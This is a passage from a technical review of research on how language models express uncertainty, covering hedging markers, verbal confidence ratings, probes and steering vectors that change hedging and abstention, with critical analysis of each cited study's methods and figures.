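The markers mostly did not keep the same order across datasets. The average rank correlation between datasets was only 0.21, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relation. Difficulty alone can't explain this, because it would have left the order unchanged, with "probably" always below "certainly".

Some of this disorder could be noise. The analysis included any marker that appeared at least ten times. If answers with a given marker are right 70% of the time, accuracy measured over ten appearances has a standard error of 14 points, about as large as the typical spread between markers within a dataset. However, when Liu, Zong and colleagues required 100 appearances, the average rank correlation was still 0.21. The spread between markers shrank by more than a third, so some of the apparent differences between hedges were probably noise.

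They also criticise the models for hardly ever using phrases that mark an answer as almost certainly wrong. Only 4 of the 49 combinations of model and dataset had a marker with an accuracy below 10%. This criticism is weaker than it seems, because most of the datasets are yes/no or multiple-choice. A guess on a yes/no question is right half the time, so even a phrase that means "I have no idea" should have an accuracy near 50%.

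### Letting each model define its own hedges

Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, also ignore how a hedge sounds to people, but they compare it with the model's consistency instead of its accuracy. Earlier studies of consistency scored hedges by how decisive they sound to human readers. A model that wrote "perhaps" whenever it was nearly sure would fail that test, although someone who knew its habits could interpret it correctly. People also read hedges differently depending on the context, so there is no single human meaning to judge a model by. Liu and Cohan therefore require only that a model use each hedge in a stable way.

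Their measure, marker internal confidence, is the average confidence of the sentences in which a marker appears. They estimate a sentence's confidence by sampling more answers to the same question and taking the share that don't contradict the sentence. If 4 of 20 contradict it, its confidence is 0.8. They also treat the absence of a hedge as a marker.

The study tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 datasets and used seven measures. Two are the average errors when a marker's value is used to predict the confidence of new sentences. Averaged over the models, the error was 0.12 for sentences from the same dataset and 0.20 for sentences from a different one, on a scale from 0 to 1. Two more measure how much one marker's value varies between datasets and how much the markers differ from each other within a dataset. The other three measure how well the ranking of markers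 correlates between datasets, and how well marker values correlate with accuracy and with a score based on human readings of the hedges.

The rank correlations were much higher than those of the accuracy study, at 0.68 or above for 11 of the 13 models. But the results for five of the models show that much of this agreement came from the difference between hedging and not hedging at all.

| Model | Error, same dataset | Error, other datasets | Spread between markers | Rank correlation | Rank correlation, hedges only |
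|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.86 | 0.39 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.16 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.79 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.11 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.27 |

For most of these models, a reader can learn something about an answer's accuracy from whether it contains a hedge, but much less from which hedge it is. Qwen3-1.7B is an exception that is hard to explain by general ability, because the model is small.

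Liu and Cohan found that larger models in a family usually had smaller errors, which they interpret as more stable use of hedges. Errors could also be small because a model gives nearly the same answer every time. Almost all of its sentences would then have a confidence near 1, and any marker would predict that well. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the smallest errors in the study (0.08 and 0.12), but no model's markers differed less from each other (a spread of 0.08), and its markers had the lowest rank correlation (0.32).

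Some hedging may be habit. *Saying More Than They Know* (Bakhshi, 2026) found that argumentative texts by language models had twice the human density of "performed hesitancy", phrases that sound uncertain without pointing to any evidence.

### Consistency and correctness as separate targets

Hedging that matches a model's consistency often matches correctness too, because a model that keeps changing its answer is usually guessing. It doesn't match correctness when the model repeats the same mistake every time.

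Ji, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations*, report that Llama 3.1, when asked "What is a third divided by a half?", took "a third" to be 3, divided it by 0.5 and answered 6. The right answer is two-thirds. When they sampled ten more answers and grouped them by meaning, all ten fell into one group, so the measured uncertainty was zero. Some of the samples break off before reaching an answer, so the model may have been less consistent than this suggests. By that measure, a plain "The answer is 6" matches the model's consistency perfectly, while "I'm not sure, but it may be 6" would count as a mismatch, even though it would be more useful to the reader.

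Such cases limit what consistent hedging can achieve. Ji and colleagues measure consistency by semantic entropy, which is high when sampled answers are spread over many meanings and zero when they all share one. For three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, it distinguished false answers from other responses with an AUROC of 0.72 to 0.79 on TriviaQA and 0.57 to 0.65 on NQ-Open, a set of open questions answerable from Wikipedia. AUROC depends only on ranking, so hedges that tracked this entropy exactly would do no better, and on NQ-Open they would give readers only a weak guide to which answers are false.

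### Asking a model to hedge

The simplest intervention is to tell the model to hedge when it is uncertain. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on 10 datasets and found that, without this instruction, they hardly hedged even when their answers varied widely. The instruction helped somewhat, and its exact wording made little difference.

They then asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to write more elaborate instructions. The most successful ones described the model as highly aware of its own uncertainty and gave examples of hedging phrases. These instructions raised the average faithfulness score by up to 0.30 compared with no instruction and by up to 0.24 compared with the simple one, while accuracy stayed roughly the same.

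Faithfulness here means agreement between wording and consistency. For an answer that makes *N* claims, the score is

F = 1 − (1/N) · Σ |dec(Aₙ) − conf(Aₙ)|

where dec(Aₙ) is how decisive the wording of claim *n* sounds, as rated from 0 to 1 by another language model, and conf(Aₙ) is the share of 20 further answers that agree with the claim (answers that neither support nor contradict it count as half). The overall score averages *F* so that every level of confidence from 0 to 1 counts equally.

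A model can score well on *F* even if its hedges don't show which claims are uncertain. If its confidence is spread evenly from 0 to 1 and it never hedges, dec is always 1, so *F* equals its confidence and averages 0.5, about what most models scored without instructions. If it instead hedges every claim to the same middling degree, dec is always 0.5. Its confidence then differs from dec by 0.25 on average, so it scores 0.75.

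Liu, Yona and colleagues compared versions of the elaborate instructions on PopQA, a set of questions about often obscure people and works. Across four models, the best averages ranged from 0.64 for the smallest model to 0.75 for GPT-4o mini. The models could have got these scores by hedging everything equally, though they may not have done so.

Liu, Yona and colleagues argue that the description of self-awareness is crucial, because scores fell when they kept only the examples of hedging. But the examples alone still produced between half and just over three-quarters of the improvement over the simple instruction, depending on the model. Much of the gain may come from showing the model how to hedge, without it drawing on its own uncertainty.

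People preferred the answers produced with the elaborate instructions to those produced with the simple one 83% of the time. But preference doesn't measure errors, and the main results report faithfulness and accuracy, not the number of confident errors. If a model hedges more and its accuracy stays the same, it must make fewer confident errors, unless all the extra hedges fall on right answers. Indiscriminate hedging would therefore also reduce confident errors.

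Liu and Cohan tested the placement of hedges more directly. They gave four models a similar instruction and measured how much the consistency of the answers differed from one hedge to another. That spread fell in all four models, from 0.29 to 0.13 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.17 to 0.12 for Qwen3-32B, so the choice of hedge became less informative about the model's consistency. Given this result and the arithmetic of the faithfulness score, the main effect of prompting was probably to make the models hedge more, and there is little evidence that they placed their hedges better.

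Improving how well a model's hedging matches its correctness can also worsen how well it matches the model's consistency. Liu, Yona and colleagues tested a method designed to improve calibration against accuracy, in which the model states relevant facts and reflects on them before giving its confidence. Faithfulness scores, which measure the match with consistency, fell from 0.51–0.62 to 0.17–0.29. Temperature scaling, a standard statistical correction to a model's probabilities, didn't have this effect. Faithfulness rose in 8 of 16 comparisons and fell in 5.

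### Steering how much a model hedges

Ji and colleagues changed how much models hedge by editing their activations. They had a larger model judge how much uncertainty each answer expressed, and selected the questions whose answers expressed the most and the least. They then took the mean activation at the last token of the question for each group, and subtracted the low-uncertainty mean from the high-uncertainty mean. Adding the resulting vector in the middle and later layers made the models hedge more, and subtracting it made them hedge less. A vector computed from TriviaQA also worked on NQ-Open and PopQA.

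A fixed push would affect right and wrong answers alike. Ji and colleagues instead set the steering strength separately for each question *x*:

α(x) = clip(su(x) − vu(x), 0, max)

Here su is the semantic entropy rescaled to run from 0 to 1, vu is the uncertainty the model already expresses, and "clip" keeps the result between zero and a maximum. They applied the formula only to answers that a separate detector had flagged as probably false. So the vector adds the hedging, and the sampled answers and the detector determine which answers get it. The formula can't make the model hedge less, and it doesn't change the "third divided by a half" answer because su is zero there.

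Averaged over the three datasets, confident errors (false answers with little or no hedging) fell by 21% to 38%, depending on the model. The table gives the change as a percentage of all questions. The middle columns show how much of the fall came from refusing to answer and how much from hedging an answer that was still false. Both are net figures calculated from the reported rates.

| Model | Confident errors, before | Confident errors, after | Fall from refusals | Fall from hedging | Right answers, before | Right answers, after |
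|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32.4 | 22.3 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 48.5 | 46.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 46.9 | 29.1 | 11.5 | 6.3 | 45.3 | 43.4 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 48.1 | 34.6 | 5.0 | 8.5 | 35.7 | 34.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 29.7 | 23.5 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 64.1 | 62.9 |

About two-thirds of the improvement from Ji and colleagues' method in Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B came from refusals, although they present the method as a way to express degrees of uncertainty in an answer instead of refusing.

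The extra caution fell mostly on questions the model would otherwise have answered wrong. Llama 3.1 8B refused an additional 8.8% of questions, and its share of right answers fell by 2.1 points. If it had chosen those refusals at random from the questions it used to answer, that share would have fallen by about 5.3 points. On a scale from 0 to 1, expressed uncertainty rose only from 0.17 to 0.20 on right answers, but from 0.49 to 0.61 on incorrect responses. The figures for incorrect responses seem to include refusals, because the original wrong answers were almost never hedged and couldn't have averaged 0.49 by themselves. They are therefore better evidence about refusals and hedges together than about hedges alone.

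Only part of the drop in confident errors came from the hedging vector's direction. As a control, Ji and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B with random vectors on the flagged answers. On TriviaQA, confident errors fell from 23.3% to 20.1% with random vectors and to 19.0% with the hedging vector, so about three-quarters of the effect didn't depend on the direction. The hedging vector had a clearer advantage on NQ-Open, where confident errors fell from 40.2% to 35.2% with random vectors and to 26.2% with the hedging vector. Random vectors barely changed how much uncertainty the model expressed, so they probably reduced errors by disrupting the answers in some other way.

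Sampling ten answers to every question takes a lot of compute, so Ji and colleagues also tried estimating both kinds of uncertainty with linear probes on the model's activations. This worked less well. On TriviaQA, confident errors fell only from 23.3% to 22.3%. On PopQA, they fell from 33.7% to 29.7% with probes and to 21.6% with sampling, while the uncertainty expressed on right answers rose from 0.17 to 0.39 with probes and to 0.20 with sampling. Both versions used the same steering vectors, but the probes were worse at detecting when the model was uncertain, so more of the hedging ended up on right answers.

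## How a model produces its stated confidence, and what steering it changes

### Where the number comes from

A model could compute its stated confidence only when asked, from the question and its answer. Or it could assess the answer while writing it, store the result in its activations, and retrieve it when asked. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) argue for the second possibility in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, based mainly on experiments with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google.

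The prompt contains a trivia question, the model's earlier answer, a line break, and then instructions to choose one of ten categories from "No chance" to "Almost certain". It ends with "Confidence:". A model's activations at any token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so at the line break the model has processed the answer but not the request for a rating. Any confidence it stores there therefore precedes the request. However, the prompt's opening words mention an answer the model gave previously, which may be enough to suggest that some evaluation is coming.

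Kumaran and colleagues first built a steering vector from high- and low-confidence answers and added it to the model's activations at different tokens. Adding it at the line break raised or lowered the confidence rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Adding it at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35, which is consistent with a signal that starts at the line break and reaches the colon in later layers. Adding it one token after the line break had no effect. Three further tests replaced activations instead of adding to them.

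Patching tests whether the line break holds enough information to restore a rating. Kumaran and colleagues took answers that the model had rated highly and replaced the input vectors of the answer's tokens with averages from 100 other trials. This removed the information about what the answer was, and the model's rating fell to the lowest category. They then restored the original activation at one token in one layer and left everything else corrupted. Restoring the line break recovered part of the rating, with a peak at layer 25. Restoring the final colon recovered nearly all of it in the late layers, as expected, because the model computes its output from the colon's activation.

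Noising tests whether the model's confidence ratings depend on the information. Kumaran and colleagues left the answer intact and replaced the activation at one token with an average over 50 high-confidence and 50 low-confidence trials, which erases the difference between the two groups. Doing this at the line break or the colon disrupted the ratings, though again only partly.

Both results could also arise if the line break stored only the answer and later layers judged how good it was. In the swap test, which addresses this possibility, Kumaran and colleagues moved the line-break activation from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one, leaving the text of the question and answer unchanged. The rating fell, and the reverse swap raised it. Both shifts were larger than those from swapping activations between two trials with similar confidence. The line break must therefore hold something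 that varies with confidence and carries over to unrelated questions. That could be a finished confidence estimate or an input to one, such as how familiar the subject is.

To trace how information reaches the rating, Kumaran and colleagues blocked attention, the mechanism by which a model passes information from one token to later ones. Blocking attention from the final colon to the question and answer changed the first token of the rating in about 10% of trials, no more than blocking attention to an irrelevant token did. Blocking the colon's attention to the line break had no greater effect. They suspected that the hundred or more tokens of instructions between the line break and the colon were relaying the information, so they switched to a short prompt that asks for a digit from 0 to 9. With that prompt, blocking the path from the line break to the colon changed about 21% of ratings.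 Blocking the path from the answer to the line break changed about 20%, and did so in earlier layers.

These results are evidence against the idea that the model computes its confidence at the final colon. They are less decisive about the instruction tokens, where the model has already read the request and could still be assessing the answer. Blocking the direct path from the line break also left nearly four in five ratings unchanged. Kumaran and colleagues call stored confidence the dominant route, not the only one, but the blocking results alone don't establish that it is dominant.

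The main pattern also appeared on mathematics and exam questions, and in two other models. Steering was weaker in the smaller Qwen 2.5 7B. In Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model, the one exception was that noising the line break alone did not disrupt the ratings, apparently because the reasoning trace held the same information elsewhere.

Kumaran and colleagues also asked whether stated confidence just repeats the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Six summaries of those probabilities together explained only 10% of the variance in stated confidence, and the line-break activation explained a further 38%. They take this as evidence of a richer evaluation of how well the answer fits the question. But stated confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than average token probability did (AUROC 0.71 versus 0.75), so whatever else goes into stated confidence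 doesn't improve its ranking of answers.

### Separate directions for accuracy and stated confidence

Miao and Ungar looked for a better estimate of accuracy than the one a model states. They gave Qwen2.5-7B a prompt that asked only for a solution and recorded the activation at the prompt's last token, before the model had written anything. A linear probe on this activation predicted what share of 50 attempts the model would get right, and it explained 55% of the variance on new questions. A second prompt asked only for a confidence rating, and a probe on its activations explained 85% of the variance in the ratings.

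The directions of these two probes are almost perpendicular. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, stayed below 0.04 in every layer.

A right angle between the weights doesn't mean that the model ignores its estimate of accuracy when it states its confidence, because the two probes' scores can still be closely related. If activations *h* have covariance matrix Σ, the covariance between the two probes' scores is

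Cov(w₁·h, w₂·h) = w₁ᵀ Σ w₂,

which can be large even when w₁ᵀw₂ = 0. Suppose the first two coordinates of every activation are always equal. A probe that reads only the first and a probe that reads only the second have weights at right angles, yet they always give the same score. Unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly at right angles by default.

Miao and Ungar checked whether single probes had missed a shared direction by finding ten directions for each property and measuring the angles between the two sets. The average angle ranged from 76.0° to 79.6° across layers, compared with 79.1° for random sets. This makes the result more robust, but the objection about covariance still applies. When they used differences of means instead of probe weights, the two directions were somewhat aligned, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.26, so the model's stated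 confidence may draw partly on its internal estimate of accuracy.

### Reasoning and calibration

That alignment reversed when Miao and Ungar asked the model to rate its confidence and solve the problem in one response (a joint prompt). The cosine similarity between the two differences of means was negative in every layer and reached −0.63. They call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes signs of effort for signs of engagement, which would inflate its confidence on the problems that are hardest for it.

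The name is misleading because the activations come from the end of the prompt, before the model has reasoned, and the joint prompt asks for the rating before the solution. At most, the result shows an effect of being asked for a solution after the rating. Even that is uncertain, since the two prompts end differently. The confidence-only prompt ends where the model has to give its number, while the joint prompt ends with instructions for formatting the final answer. A direction measured at one of these positions may not mean the same thing at the other.

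Yoon, Kim and colleagues, in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (2025), found that models trained to reason at length state better-calibrated confidence than models that aren't. They asked for the rating at the end, when the model can take into account how its reasoning went. This and the earlier finding can both hold, because the earlier one concerns the model's state before it starts.

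Better calibration after reasoning can reflect higher accuracy alone, as it did in Xiong and colleagues' study. In Barkan and colleagues' long software tasks, reasoning models forecast no better than the others. Whether reasoning makes stated confidence more accurate probably depends on when the model gives its rating and whether the reasoning revealed any sign of a problem.

### Steering the number to match a probe

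Steering gives fairly fine control over the average rating. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, Miao and Ungar report average stated confidence of 18% at α = −0.75, 45% without steering and 86% at α = 0.75. A vector built from MATH also shifted ratings on other datasets, though much less in some models. On TriviaQA, it moved Qwen2.5-7B's average confidence only between 53% and 64%.

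Some of these figures are hard to compare. Without steering, Llama's average confidence on MMLU is 48.5% in one experiment and 18.7% in the other. The choice of vector has no effect when α is zero, so the two experiments presumably used different prompts or questions.

Since a fixed α can correct only the average, Miao and Ungar choose a different α for each question:

1. They give the model the prompt that asks only for a solution, and the accuracy probe reads the activation at its last token. A correction fitted on separate questions turns the probe's score into a target confidence *c*.
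2. On those separate questions, they try every α from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.1 and record the average confidence that the model states at each. This gives a curve *g*(α).
3. They invert the curve to find α = *g*⁻¹(*c*), the strength that produces the target confidence on average.
4. They give the model the prompt that asks only for a rating, steer it at this strength, and average 50 ratings.

The model solves the problem in a separate run without steering, so the method can't make its answers worse. The table gives the results on MATH in percentage points. The mean error is the average distance between a question's rating and the share of 50 attempts that the model got right.

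| Model | ECE, unsteered | ECE, SteerConf | ECE, steered | Mean error, unsteered | Mean error, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.9 | 46.3 | 3.7 | 20.2 | 10.5 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.1 | 24.3 | 3.3 | 40.0 | 9.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 36.0 | 19.5 | 10.7 | 36.9 | 11.8 |

The calibration error fell by a factor of 3.4 to 10.6, a wider range than the 4 to 7 that Miao and Ungar state. SteerConf, a method by Zhou, Jin and colleagues (2025), prompts the model for a confidence rating under several instructions, from cautious to confident, and combines the results. It needs no access to activations, but in Miao and Ungar's own runs it was less accurate than their method and made Llama's calibration much worse.

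However, the steering adds no information about which questions the model will get right. That information comes from the probe's estimate, which is available after step 1. Steps 2 to 4 only adjust the model's stated confidence toward that estimate, and they can introduce errors. For example, Qwen's average confidence on MATH was 66% without steering. If the probe's target for a question is also 66%, the method chooses an α of about zero and leaves the model's rating almost unchanged, even if that rating is 90%. A developer who has the probe could show its estimate to the user directly, but Miao and Ungar's main comparison doesn't include this option. Their result is good evidence that the probe works and that the rating can be controlled, but it doesn't show that the model has learned to use its own estimate when rating its confidence.

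Ji and colleagues' hedging method divides the work in the same way, but it steers only the answers that a detector flags, while Miao and Ungar's method adjusts every rating.

### Steering the decision to answer

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) studied whether a model's confidence affects its choice between answering a question and abstaining. In the first of four phases, GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B and two other models answered 1,000 four-option factual questions and could not abstain. The two measures of confidence in each answer were the probability of the chosen option, rescaled to improve its calibration, and a confidence category that the model stated when prompted separately.

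In the second phase, GPT-4o had a fifth option, abstaining, and was falsely warned that some questions might have no correct answer. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions. The probability from the first phase predicted these decisions far better than the question's difficulty or subject matter did. But abstaining raised GPT-4o's accuracy only slightly, from 63.7% when it had to answer every question to 69.1% on the questions it chose to answer.

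In the third phase, Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B. They considered only questions that it had answered correctly, and computed a margin for each:

m = max(C₁, C₂, C₃, C₄) − C₅

Here C₁ to C₄ are the probabilities of the four answers and C₅ is the probability of abstaining. The researchers selected 25 of the 75 questions with the largest margins and 25 of the 75 with the smallest, balanced so that no answer position dominated. The steering vector was the difference between the two groups' mean activations. They scaled it to 3% of the usual length of an activation, multiplied it by up to 2, and added it to the activations at the end of the prompt for 500 new questions.

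Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of these questions. At the strongest setting towards low confidence, it abstained on 66.5% and was right on 59.2% of those it answered. At the strongest setting towards high confidence, it abstained on 7.0% and was right on 53.7% of those it answered. Steering therefore greatly changed how often the model answered, but the answers it added were only slightly less accurate than the ones it would have given anyway.

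However, the vector may not represent confidence. The margin includes the probability of abstaining, which averaged 0.27 in the low-margin group and 0.12 in the high-margin group. The vector could therefore encode a tendency to abstain, in which case adding it could be expected to change how often the model abstains.

Kumaran and colleagues used mediation analysis, a statistical method for dividing an effect among the routes it might take. They attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the rule that turns confidence into a decision. But they measure the shift in confidence by the change in *m*, and because the model always chooses its most probable option, it abstains exactly when *m* is negative. The supposed cause is therefore almost the same quantity as the outcome, so a strong link between them is little evidence about whether confidence drives abstention.

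In the fourth phase, Kumaran and colleagues avoided this problem by telling the models to abstain if their confidence was below a threshold, which varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o abstained more often as the threshold rose, and its confidence from the first phase predicted its decisions about as strongly as the threshold did. But it didn't follow the rule literally. When its confidence was 80%, a threshold of about 46% was enough to make it as likely to abstain as to answer. Gemma almost ignored the original instruction at thresholds below 80%, so Kumaran and colleagues tried 20 paraphrases and kept one that made it always abstain at 100%. Models can evidently compare their confidence with a threshold, but how well they do it depends on the wording of the instruction.

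In the second and fourth phases, stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models, even when the analysis already included the probability of the answer. Yet stated confidence was worse than that probability at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. Stated confidence seems to contain something that influences the model's behavior without making its answers more accurate.

### Confidence as a sign of commitment

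*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), by the lead researcher of both Gemma 3 studies, examines this discrepancy. Commitment here means choosing to show an answer to a fictitious user instead of saying "I don't know". A model first answers a question and, in a separate step, rates its confidence. Later it sees the question and its answer again and makes this choice. The model isn't told about the choice before it gives its rating.

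Kumaran measured how well the rating predicts each outcome, and took the difference:

gap = AUROC for the later decision − AUROC for correctness

Four models answered two sets of questions without reasoning. For ratings in categories, the gap was positive in all eight combinations of model and question set, from 0.05 to 0.26. For the probability of the chosen answer, it was close to zero or negative in seven of the eight. That probability also predicted correctness better, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, compared with 0.53 to 0.65 for the ratings. The difference persisted with a more neutral prompt for the decision whether to abstain, although that prompt cut GPT-4o's abstentions on one set from 72% to 35%.

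We would expect a positive gap from any agent that acts on an imperfect estimate. A person's stated chance of rain probably predicts whether they take an umbrella better than it predicts rain, but it is still an estimate of the chance of rain. Kumaran recognises that a model might likewise apply a threshold to a genuine but noisy estimate of correctness. To test this, he removed the part of each rating that the answer's probability could predict. The remainder still predicted the later decision (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median 0.49). He argues that pure noise would have predicted neither.

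That argument holds only if the noise affects the rating and not the decision. If a model overestimates its chance of being right about some obscure subject, it will both give a high rating and commit to the answer, so the error will predict the decision. The test shows that the rating and the decision share something unrelated to correctness, but not whether that is a readiness to commit or a mistaken belief about the answer. Part of the link may also come from the set-up, since the model rates and decides while rereading its answer, whereas the probability comes from when it first chose that answer.

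Reasoning didn't close the gap. When four reasoning models answered four sets of questions, some of them very hard, the gap was positive in 15 of the 16 combinations, with a median of 0.16. At best, their ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.77, higher than for any model that answered without reasoning, though the questions were partly different. The probability of the final answer was a less useful comparison for these models, because by the end of a long reasoning trace, a model often assigns a probability near 1 to the answer it will write.

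Kumaran found a similar pattern in the activations of Gemma 4 31B. Immediately after the answer, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining, a probe predicted whether it would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, while a probe for correctness reached only 0.66. The two directions were almost exactly at right angles, as in Miao and Ungar's work, and the same caution applies. The gap between the probes is also somewhat expected, because the model decides without any randomness after reading the same question and answer. Its decision therefore depends on its own processing and the wording of the prompt, while correctness also depends on facts outside the model.

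To find out whether stated confidence has an influence of its own, Kumaran built two steering vectors from activations at that point. One is the difference between answers with high and low ratings (v_R), and the other is the difference between answers with high and low probabilities (v_P). He then split them into a shared part, which points midway between the two, and two separate parts. The part that belongs only to the ratings is

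v_R − (v_R · u_P) u_P,

where u_P is v_P scaled to length 1. Subtracting the second term removes everything in v_R that points along v_P. In layers 31 to 40, the cosine similarity between the two vectors was 0.35 to 0.48. The square of this number gives the share of v_R's squared length that lies along v_P, so 12% to 23% was common to both and the rest was separate.

Kumaran steered only with the separate parts, adding them when the model decided whether to answer. Pushing the part that belongs only to the ratings towards low confidence made Gemma 4 abstain more often. Pushing it towards high confidence reduced abstention by a smaller amount, perhaps because the model abstained on only about 15% of questions without steering. The part that belongs only to the probabilities also changed the abstention rate. Stated confidence and answer probability therefore seem to have partly independent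 effects on whether the model answers.

The steering vectors were 12% as long as the activation, the smallest size that worked reliably. Kumaran compared steering with no steering, but not with random vectors of the same length, and almost any disruption could make a model that rarely abstains do so more often. The smaller change in the opposite direction is better evidence that the vector's direction matters. How well the split isolates stated confidence is also unclear, because removing v_P leaves any information about the answer's probability that lies along other directions. In Gemma 3, the two vectors had a cosine similarity of about 0.80, too close for Kumaran to separate them usefully, so the evidence for an independent effect comes from a single model.

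## Steering a model's view of its own ability

The steering vectors in the previous section came from a model's confidence in particular answers. In *Decomposing and Steering Functional Metacognition in Large Language Models*, Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tried to steer a model's broader view of its own ability before it starts on a problem. They report that pushing this view upwards in Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, raised its accuracy on GSM8K's school mathematics problems from 25% to 44%. If they are right, a model can get problems wrong because it underrates itself, and adding one vector can correct those errors.

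### Two prefixes and a direction

Li and colleagues define "self-assessed capability" by contrasting two prompt prefixes. One is "You are a mathematical expert with years of experience. This should be straightforward." The other is "You are a small model that often makes mistakes. Try your best." They made 200 pairs of prompts, each with the same GSM8K question after both prefixes, and recorded the activation at the last token of each prompt. They then trained a linear probe at every layer to identify the prefix, using 80% of the prompts for training and the rest for testing. The best probe's accuracy was 80% in Qwen3-14B, lower in a smaller model and higher in larger ones.

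They built five more directions from other pairs of prefixes. These directions concern whether the model is taking a test, how much is at stake, how briefly it should answer, how expert its audience is, and whether it should keep strictly to the question.

To steer, they took the probe's weights *w* from its most accurate layer, scaled them to length 1, and added them to the activation while the model answered new GSM8K questions:

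h' = h + α · w/‖w‖, with α = −1, 0 or +1

A positive α pushes activations towards the "expert" prefix and a negative α pushes them towards the "small model" one. The added vector always has length 1, so the relative size of the push depends on the length of the activations, which Li and colleagues don't report. If an activation had 5,000 coordinates, each about 1 in size, its length would be about 71 and the push would be about 1.4% of that. Kumaran needed a push of 12% to affect abstention reliably in Gemma 4.

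The researchers use the prefix to make a claim about the model's ability, then judge the effect from how the model writes and whether it gets the answer right. They never ask the model what it can do, and it makes no forecast, states no confidence and has no option to delegate.

### What counts as confident writing

For each direction *d*, a formula turns a reply *r* into a composite score:

s_d(r) = Σ wᵢ⁺ · min(φᵢ(r), 1) − Σ wⱼ⁻ · min(φⱼ(r), 1)

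Each φ is a feature of the text, such as the number of section headers, rescaled and capped at 1 so that no feature can dominate. The first sum covers features that count towards the state, and the second covers those that count against it. Li and colleagues set the weights by hand.

Five features raise the score for self-assessed capability: word count, section headers, markers such as "Step 1", LaTeX notation for formulas, and confident words such as "clearly" and "obviously". Only hedging words, such as "maybe" and "I think", lower it. Li and colleagues also counted self-corrections and predicted that they would fall as self-assessed capability rose, but the list of features in the score doesn't include them.

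Four of the six features therefore measure length and layout. In one of the paper's examples, Qwen3-30B works out how much money is left in a bank account. It uses 2,292 tokens with the expert prefix and 810 with the other, and the longer reply has numbered steps and displayed formulas. Both replies give the right answer, $4, and the short one contains no hedge in the text the paper prints. The long one is rated as more confident because it is longer and more formal.

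The table compares the effect of changing the prefix with the effect of steering from α = −1 to α = +1. The length ratio is the average token count with the expert prefix divided by the average with the other prefix. These counts seem to include hidden reasoning, since the paper lists a reply of only the letter "E" at 4,678 tokens.

| Model | Score, expert prefix | Score, "small model" prefix | Change from prefix | Length ratio | Change from steering |
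|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 4.12 | 3.29 | +0.83 | 1.24 | +0.14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 4.74 | 2.63 | +2.11 | 1.48 | +0.29 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4.35 | 2.48 | +1.88 | 1.43 | −0.14 |
| Qwen3-235B | 5.83 | 3.93 | +1.90 | 1.27 | −0.44 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 2.40 | 2.33 | +0.07 | 0.59 | +0.07 |

The prefix had a clear effect in all four Qwen models. But Li and colleagues report only the composite score and the length for this comparison, so the prefix may have changed the length and layout of the answers without changing how often the models hedged.

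Steering moved the score much less than the prefix did, by about a sixth as much in the smallest model and a seventh as much in Qwen3-14B, and it moved the score the wrong way in the two largest Qwen models. In their summary, Li and colleagues average the absolute size of the changes, so a change in the wrong direction counts as evidence of steerability as much as one in the right direction. They attribute the reversal in Qwen3-30B to a representation that is "more deeply entangled" in larger models. That is possible, but they offer no separate evidence for it, and a vector with no consistent effect would also produce both rises and falls.

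### Hedging and self-correction under steering

Li and colleagues break the steering results down by feature for three of the five models. They give only the composite score for Qwen3-235B and Llama 4 Scout, without saying how many questions they used. The next table shows averages per reply for the two mid-sized models, each tested on 16 questions.

| Measure | 14B, α = −1 | 14B, α = 0 | 14B, α = +1 | 30B, α = −1 | 30B, α = 0 | 30B, α = +1 |
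|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedging words | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 4.69 | 3.19 | 5.38 |
| Confident words | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.06 | 0.31 |
| Self-corrections | 1.19 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 4.31 | 3.50 | 3.13 |
| LaTeX count | 3.19 | 3.63 | 4.63 | 11.2 | 10.9 | 10.7 |
| Section headers | 1.38 | 1.44 | 1.88 | 2.75 | 2.56 | 2.44 |
| Step markers | 1.44 | 1.56 | 1.69 | – | – | – |
| Words | 158 | 147 | 148 | 508 | 503 | 503 |
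| Right answers | 25% | 38% | 44% | 88% | 88% | 81% |
| Composite score | 3.36 | 3.37 | 3.66 | 4.77 | 4.64 | 4.63 |

For the 14-billion-parameter model, Li and colleagues report that steering reduced hedging by 57%. This involves very little text. Multiplying the averages by 16 gives a fall from seven hedging words to three in total, and a rise from one confident word to two. Qwen3-30B hedged more often, and its hedging increased whether they steered towards high or low capability. This suggests either noise or a general disturbance of the model's output, rather than control over how certain it sounds.

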